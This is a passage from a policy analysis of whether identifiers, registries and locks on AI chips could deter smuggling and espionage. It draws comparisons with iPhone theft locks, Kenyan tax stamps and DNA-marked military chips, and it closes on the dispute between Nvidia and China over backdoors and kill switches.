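One explanation is illicit software that could reset stolen iPhones and bypass Apple's protections, as 9to5Mac reported in June 2026. Using such software on each additional phone costs almost nothing, as with the shared flaw in the earlier cost calculation.

#### London in 2026

Apple strengthened its security in 2026 and agreed to exchange identifiers of stolen phones with the police. According to GMX, the Metropolitan Police commissioner said thieves had failed to reset the vast majority of phones stolen in recent weeks. Phone thefts and robberies in London were already falling, from 81,439 in 2024 to 71,867 in 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) reports 39,793 such crimes for January to August 2026, 19% fewer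 than the same months of 2025.

Policing probably accounts for most of the fall in offences in London. The police were running their largest campaign against phone theft at the time, with drones, fast electric bikes and twice as many officers in the West End. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*, London had 6,700 fewer offences in the first five months of 2026 than a year earlier, and 4,500 of that reduction came in Westminster, which includes much of the West End. Offences fell by 46% there and by only about 10% in the rest of London. Apple's change applied worldwide, so it can't easily explain such a large difference between neighbourhoods.

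The two releases together also imply a fall of about 16% from June to August, after the agreement with Apple became public, compared with 20.6% from January to May. The lock may need more time to work, since street thieves will keep stealing iPhones until the gangs stop paying for them. Criminals have been wrapping phones in foil to block tracking and posing as trusted organisations to trick owners into revealing their passwords, while some threaten the owners instead.

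### Cigarette stamps in Kenya

Kenya has marked cigarette packs to stop untaxed sales. It introduced paper stamps in 2003, but these did little good because criminals could easily counterfeit or steal them and officials had to count them by hand, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Track and Trace Systems to Address the Illicit Trade of Tobacco Products*.

In November 2013 Kenya's government began using a system that tracks each pack of cigarettes. Officers check the stamps on packs with handheld readers that send data to the tax authority (WHO 2021). Shopkeepers and distributors who sell unstamped packs risk a fine and up to three years in prison. Since 2016 smokers have also been able to check a pack with a phone app. Kenya also monitors export cargo electronically to stop untaxed exports from returning to local shops. In *Kenya*, a World Bank study, Ross judged the combination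 of tracking and cargo monitoring the most effective measure the country had tried. Because the two operated together, it is hard to tell how much the stamps achieved on their own.

The tax authority reported success, and by WHO's account illicit cigarettes fell to about 5% of the market. The tobacco industry reports much higher figures. BAT Kenya's *Illegal tobacco trade* put the illicit share at over 25% at the end of 2022. A report by the research company Kantar, covered in allAfrica's *Kenya Loses Sh9bn Yearly to Illicit Cigarette Trade*, found that it had risen from 27% to 37% in a year. The industry's estimate for 2025 was 47%, according to Mwita (2026) in *Industry raises alarm as illicit cigarettes now take up 47% of market*.

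Both sides have a stake in the figures. The tax authority was assessing its own system, and British American Tobacco uses the illicit trade as an argument against high taxes. Tobacco Tactics' *Kenya- BAT’s Tactics to Influence Track and Trace Tender* also documents industry lobbying over who would supply the tracking system. The true level of illicit trade is therefore uncertain, but the upward trend is harder to dismiss because the industry had the same reason to exaggerate every year.

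BAT Kenya says people evade the system with fake stamps, diverted exports and smuggled cigarettes. Mwita reports that most illicit packs now come from Uganda, some through South Sudan. Smugglers don't need to forge stamps for these packs if shopkeepers will sell them unstamped and smokers will buy them for the lower price. The stamps may have made Kenya's own manufacturers and importers more honest without much reducing this smuggling.

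### Microchips for the US military

The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys parts for the US armed forces, had more leverage than Kenya's inspectors because it could refuse to buy unmarked chips. From August 2012, it required suppliers to mark microchips with ink containing plant DNA, which a handheld device can detect, according to Route Fifty's *DLA using botanical DNA to prevent tech counterfeiting* (2013).

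*DLA, industry fight counterfeits with DNA technology* (Reece, 2012) describes the six-month pilot that came first. The chipmaker Altera marked chips with ink during production to find out whether the marks would survive the heat and still be readable. They did, but the pilot did not test how the marks affected counterfeiters.

The only available result comes from Electronic Design's *New Technology, Based on Plant DNA, Thwarts Counterfeit Military Parts* (2013), which credits the programme with stopping counterfeits in three incidents during roughly its first year. The same article mentions more than a million counterfeit parts found in the military supply chain. Three interceptions could mean that counterfeiters had given up or that inspectors were missing most of the fakes. To measure deterrence, the agency would have needed to test random samples of chips from before and after the rule,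 or compare marked types of part with unmarked ones.

Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal 2012 had also tightened the rules on counterfeits for defence contractors, so even a clear fall would have had two possible causes. MHL News reports that the DNA requirement applied to one class of microchips and only to the agency's own purchases. A counterfeiter could still try to sell the same chips to a contractor.

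The Defense Logistics Agency evidently still thinks marking is worthwhile. It began marking chips itself at its Ohio test centre in December 2014 (Defense Logistics Agency, 2015). It later issued a notice asking industry for technologies that could match or improve on DNA for tracing a chip to its vendor once it is out of its packaging. Like DARPA's SHIELD tags, these marks help buyers who want to check a part, but the buyer of a smuggled AI chip does not want to check it.

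### When marking deters

The iPhone lock at its best and the military's purchasing rule both required people to pass a check before they could use or sell the goods. Anyone who failed could not use the phone or make the sale, and nobody had to find the offender first. Kenya's law sets harsher penalties, but a shopkeeper faces them only if an officer comes in and scans the packs. Colombia's long list of owners added little because a thief could still export the phone or sell it for parts.

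Where the check happens also matters. Pakistan blocks phones on which nobody has paid import tax. Its system sends operators a new blocklist every hour, according to GSMA, which considers the scheme cumbersome and expensive. A trader can't easily avoid the block by taking the phone elsewhere, because the customer wants to use it in Pakistan. But a stolen phone that British operators block may still work in Algeria.

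### How AI chips compare

AI chips are more like British phones than Pakistani ones. The United States wants to keep them out of China, but smuggled chips will be used there, where selling them is legal and the authorities have no reason to block them. A serial number doesn't stop a chip from running in Shanghai, even if an American official would recognise it at once. State-backed buyers make the problem worse, because they may pay extra for chips and can use government laboratories to defeat a lock.

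A phone is also of little use offline, so mobile operators and Apple get repeated chances to check it. But the owner of an AI chip can train models with it without connecting it to the public internet.

Smuggling also usually has no victim to report the loss. A person whose phone has been stolen wants it blocked, although Farrell notes that people without insurance have little incentive to tell the police. The registered holder of a smuggled chip may be the smuggler, so a blocklist that relied on reports would miss that chip.

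In other respects, AI chips should be easier to control. Apple was able to introduce its lock without persuading 800 phone companies to join, and Nvidia's large share of the market gives it a similar advantage. There are also far fewer large buyers of AI chips than owners of phones, so a registry could follow up missing chips individually. The chips' high prices justify spending more on each check, though they also justify a more expensive attack.

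Tagging could also deter chip smugglers more than phone thieves, because smugglers have to pay for their goods. If a lock cuts a stolen phone's street price by 15%, from £350 to about £300, the thief still makes about £300. But suppose a smuggler buys a chip for $30,000 and would normally sell it for $35,000. If a lock or the loss of software support made the chip worth 15% less to the buyer, the smuggler would get $29,750 and lose $250. A fairly small drop in value could therefore stop an ordinary smuggler, unless a state-backed buyer made up the difference.

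A registry alone wouldn't reduce the chip's value in China, so its automatic penalty would have to fall on the intermediary. Refusing the intermediary's new orders while its earlier chips are overdue for a check would impose such a penalty, much as the military's purchasing rule did.

Some demand would also move to unmarked goods, as it may have done from Apple to Samsung. Chinese companies could buy older AI chips or more of Huawei's. Sastry and colleagues list "decoupling" among the risks of controlling computing power, since countries might respond by building separate supply chains. That might still be better for the United States than losing its newest chips to smugglers, but China would lose less computing power than the fall in smuggling suggests.

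Unlike a registry, a lock that disabled the chips would affect the final user, but it could also hurt honest owners. Researchers at Michigan State University found six weaknesses in the system for blocking lost and stolen phones, and showed on working 4G and 5G networks that an attacker could cut off a phone that hadn't been lost or stolen. GSMA warns that a central "kill switch" could create a greater security risk than the thefts it was meant to prevent. For AI chips, the same kind of attack could shut down a lawful data centre.

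## Espionage: which kinds of spying an identifier could hinder

In a 2024 press release, the University of Cambridge suggested that an identifier could prevent industrial espionage. In their passage on the registry, Sastry and colleagues give it a narrower purpose, which is to trace diverted chips. Whether an identifier could prevent espionage depends on what the spy wants. Smugglers and phone thieves have to move the goods, but a spy often wants only information and can copy it without moving any chips.

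### Smuggled chips in foreign agencies

A foreign army or intelligence service could use smuggled AI chips to search intercepted messages or satellite images. A tag might make the chips harder to get, but it can't interfere with the searches.

Suppose chip 4471 is smuggled from Malaysia to a military laboratory in China. The laboratory's staff can read its ID but have no reason to report it. If American officials check the registered holder's chips, they will find this one missing and can question the holder and block its next order. They won't learn who is using the chip or for what, and the chip will keep working.

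An intelligence service may also need far fewer chips than a company training a frontier model, which would make the loss harder to detect. If 500 chips are missing from a registry of a million, 300 random checks have a 14% chance of detecting at least one missing chip. A 95% chance would take about 6,000 checks.

Even a prompt alert helps only if investigators can act on it. Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe*, summarises a Bloomberg report about Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the missing GPUs. Nvidia's general counsel reportedly called a senior Commerce Department official about the case in 2025, after which BIS staff faced restrictions on investigating Megaspeed. The Justice Department later asked BIS to pause its case, though perhaps only because criminal prosecutors wanted to go first.

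#### The TSMC die in Huawei's accelerator

A teardown exposed the diversion of TSMC's chips to Huawei, without the use of a registry or serial number. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, opened Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC. TechInsights alerted TSMC, which told the US government. The die reportedly matched one that Sophgo had ordered, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

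The die's design was enough to link it to a customer, because a factory makes a custom design for whoever ordered it. A fused ID could have added the production lot, and therefore the date and the order. With the IDs of every die in that order, officials could have asked Sophgo to produce a random sample of the dies, which might have exposed the diversion earlier. But TSMC already knew who its customer was, and an ID on the die wouldn't have shown TSMC where the chips went next.

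### Tampered and counterfeit chips

Identifiers are much more useful to data centre operators who fear that a spy has tampered with their hardware. The spy might have intercepted a delivery and replaced some of the chips or altered their firmware.

An American AI company that buys 10,000 chips from Nvidia could guard against substitutes by having Nvidia send it a list of the chips' public keys, separately from the chips. When the servers arrive, the company has each chip sign a challenge. A counterfeit can't produce a valid signature, and a genuine Nvidia chip that somebody has swapped in will have a public key that isn't on the list. The signed reports should also reveal altered firmware.

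The company learns all this before it runs sensitive work on the chips, and it doesn't need a government registry to do so. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* describes a similar use of location tracking. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect them from theft and other security breaches.

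A complete counterfeit is probably the least likely form of this attack. Nobody can cheaply make a fake that runs as fast as an H100, so an ordinary performance test would expose the counterfeit. A careful spy would more likely leave the GPU unchanged and add a small listening device to the circuit board, or tamper with the server's management controller. The GPU would still sign every challenge correctly. The company would need identifiers and firmware checks for the other components, and physical inspections of some boards, to detect such changes.

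A chip with a back door in its original design would also pass the check, because Nvidia would have certified it with the back door included. And a spy who intercepts a shipment has physical access to the hardware, which researchers used to defeat attestation in 2025. The check makes this kind of spying harder, but it doesn't prove that a chip is clean.

### Theft of chip designs and manufacturing secrets

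The 2025 arrests at TSMC involved ordinary industrial espionage, which no chip identifier would have hindered. According to Fortune (2025), Taiwanese prosecutors arrested six people, including a former employee of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking machines to TSMC.

Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports the court's findings and the prosecutors' account. The engineer, Chen Li-ming, left TSMC for Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, then repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information about the etching equipment in TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced at the time. The subsidiary could use the information to improve its machines and win more orders from TSMC.

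*台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, explains how Chen got TSMC's internal files. Colleagues opened them on their work laptops, and he photographed the screens with his phone. Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database, so he borrowed the accounts and passwords of colleagues who didn't know what he was doing.

A registry would have shown nothing unusual, because no chips moved. Stricter control of passwords and phones would have been far more relevant than a number on each die. TSMC discovered the leak through an internal investigation and reported it on 8 July 2025. A court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison and Chen Wei-chieh to six, and Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court rejected their appeals in July 2026. Tokyo Electron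 said it had found no evidence that the secrets had reached third parties.

That case benefited a supplier, but in a newer one the alleged destination was China. In July 2026, prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees for allegedly stealing confidential technology that they intended to transfer there (Chen, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*). One of them, a former deputy manager, allegedly copied 21 documents. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network with links to the Chinese military. The charges are unproven. As in the earlier case, the alleged theft did not involve moving any chips.

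A spy can also learn about a design by buying a finished chip and taking it apart, as TechInsights did with Huawei's chips. A registry might record the purchase, but the spy needs only one chip, and a random sample of 300 chips from a million has a 0.03% chance of including it.

#### One company, two allegations

The allegations about Megaspeed involve both smuggling and spying. According to *AI and spies* (2026), the New York Times reported in October 2026 that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, an executive linked to the company, had been passing information to Beijing. The newspaper also reported suspicions that Megaspeed was steering Nvidia chips to China.

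China's foreign ministry called the spying allegation groundless, according to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026). Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security, according to EconoTimes' *China Tells U.S. Not to Use Nvidia Spy Allegations* (2026).

If both allegations were true, a registry could show that Megaspeed no longer had chips it had bought, but it couldn't detect what two people told each other. *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since created posts for a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president for intelligence and national security. People in those jobs can at least look into personal relationships and access to confidential information.

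### Theft of AI models

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that the computer adjusts during training. A spy who copies them has the model. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection can send in about two and a quarter hours. Copying the weights doesn't move the chips, so every entry in the registry stays correct and the registry doesn't reveal the theft.

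A device key can help protect a model's weights from theft if the owner makes decryption depend on it. The owner encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key on a separate server. Before a machine can run the model, its chips have to sign a challenge with their device keys. The server sends the decryption key only if the chips are on the owner's approved list and their firmware is acceptable. A spy who copies the encrypted file to an unapproved machine can't read it.

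This arrangement uses attestation for roughly what Nvidia designed it for. Again, the owner's list is enough, so a government doesn't need to know who has the chips. A serial number would be almost useless here because it is so easy to copy.

The lock doesn't stop an employee who can change the approved list, or an intruder who takes control of the software after it has decrypted the weights. It also doesn't stop someone from asking the model millions of questions and training an imitation on the answers. In all these cases, the chips would be genuine and would attest correctly.

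### The registry as a target

A registry could also create new opportunities for spies. Sastry and colleagues warn about spying on reports of computing power use, though, rather than on a list of chip owners. They add that secrets could also leak through staff who move between the regulator and competing companies, or from one country to another. If the reports gave clues about how to improve a model, leaks could help rivals catch up and undermine the regulation's purpose.

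A list of chip owners contains less information than those reports, but it would still interest a rival. Suppose the registry shows that a developer has acquired another 100,000 H100s. If the chips run for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, they can do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A rival could therefore estimate the size of the developer's next big training run months before any announcement.

A spy who could edit the registry might do more damage than one who could only copy it, for example by marking chip 4471 as scrapped after it had gone to China. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the records would make such a change detectable, but it wouldn't restore the secrecy of records already stolen.

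#### What serial numbers give away

Even a passive number can help outsiders estimate production if manufacturers assign numbers in order. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated how many tanks Germany was building from the serial numbers on captured ones.

The simplest version of the method estimates the total as *m*(1 + 1/*k*) − 1, where *m* is the highest number in a random sample of *k* items numbered from 1. If somebody sees five chips and the highest number is 9,000, the estimate is 9,000 × 1.2 − 1, or 10,799 chips. Manufacturers can prevent such estimates by assigning numbers at random. Public keys don't have the problem, because they aren't sequential.

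#### What location checks give away

A system that checks where chips are would collect more sensitive data than a registry of owners. Tech Policy Press warns that such a system could expose sensitive locations more than it protects them. This risk is minor for a commercial data centre whose location is already public, but more serious for a military or intelligence site whose existence is secret.

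The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that companies would keep the data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This limits what the government sees, but spies would then target the companies. The Fund also says that timing would reveal a chip's position only to within about 50 miles, which may overstate the precision. A signal in fibre travels 50 miles and back in 0.8 milliseconds, so that accuracy would require a nearby landmark server and a chip that signs almost instantly. A less precise system would protect privacy better but would be less useful against smugglers.

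### A number, a key and a remote control

Much of the argument over backdoors comes from treating three different features as one.

| Feature | What an outsider can learn | What an outsider can make the chip do |
|---|---|---|
| Passive number | Which chip it is, if somebody reads the number and reports it honestly | Nothing |
| Key that answers queries | Which chip it is, what firmware it runs, and roughly how far away it is if the outsider times the reply | Sign a reply, if the operator passes the query on |
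| Remote control | Depends on the design | Slow down, stop or refuse to start |

A signed reply can leave out a customer's data, a model's weights and any description of the work in progress. But it shows which chips run outdated firmware, and that could help an attacker choose a target.

A key can also give its issuer some influence over the chip. If Nvidia cancelled a chip's certificate, the chip would still compute, but a customer whose software requires a valid certificate would refuse to use it. A manufacturer that can sign firmware could in principle add a shutdown command through an update, although the owner would normally have to install it. An identifier works without either power, but a buyer who distrusts the manufacturer has reason to ask about both.

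### China's summons and the backdoor dispute

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export restrictions. The regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks", according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). The United States had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier.

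Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. In it, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claimed that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The statement didn't describe a flaw in the H20 or offer evidence that the chip had a shutdown mechanism. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips, and had suggested that people in sensitive jobs use domestic chips.

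China had good reason to expect tracking. The US government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended exploring location verification. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed that officials were discussing "software or physical changes" to chips to improve tracking, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The fear of remote shutdown also had some basis. US Representative Bill Foster had already told Reuters of his plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and the University of Cambridge's press release had mentioned technology for disabling chips remotely in extreme circumstances. But these proposals are poor evidence that the H20 already had tracking or remote shutdown.

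Commercial interests may have influenced both sides. China wants its companies to buy more domestic chips, and Nvidia wanted to sell the H20. A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs puts the likely fine for a company at no more than 500,000 yuan. A formal security review would have been a much larger threat. After the American memory maker Micron failed one in 2023, some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using its products.

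In August 2025 Beijing urged local companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). That caution makes sense for a military laboratory, because no customer can inspect a chip's tens of billions of transistors and rule out a hidden circuit.

#### Nvidia's objection and the reply

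Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and set out its wider objection in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who discovered it could use it. It compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

Its main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government was to have access to the keys so it could read encrypted messages, and researchers found serious flaws in the system. This is a strong argument against secret access and remote shutdown, but a much weaker one against a device key, because someone who stole every public key in a registry still couldn't read any data or shut down a chip.

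The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes a similar distinction in defending the Chip Security Act. It argues that software for timing replies would run separately from the chip's other work and could neither read that work nor shut the chip down. It also says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars interpreting the bill as requiring them, so a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and another law could require one.

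Nvidia itself accepts software that customers control and know about. Its own location check fitted that description while it was optional. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the check would use the GPUs' confidential computing features. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its data-centre GPUs would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where the hardware is, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. A check that Nvidia announces publicly isn't a backdoor, and checking a location doesn't require the power to switch off a chip. But those providers can no longer decline the check and remain in good standing with Nvidia, so they have to trust the company more than they did before.
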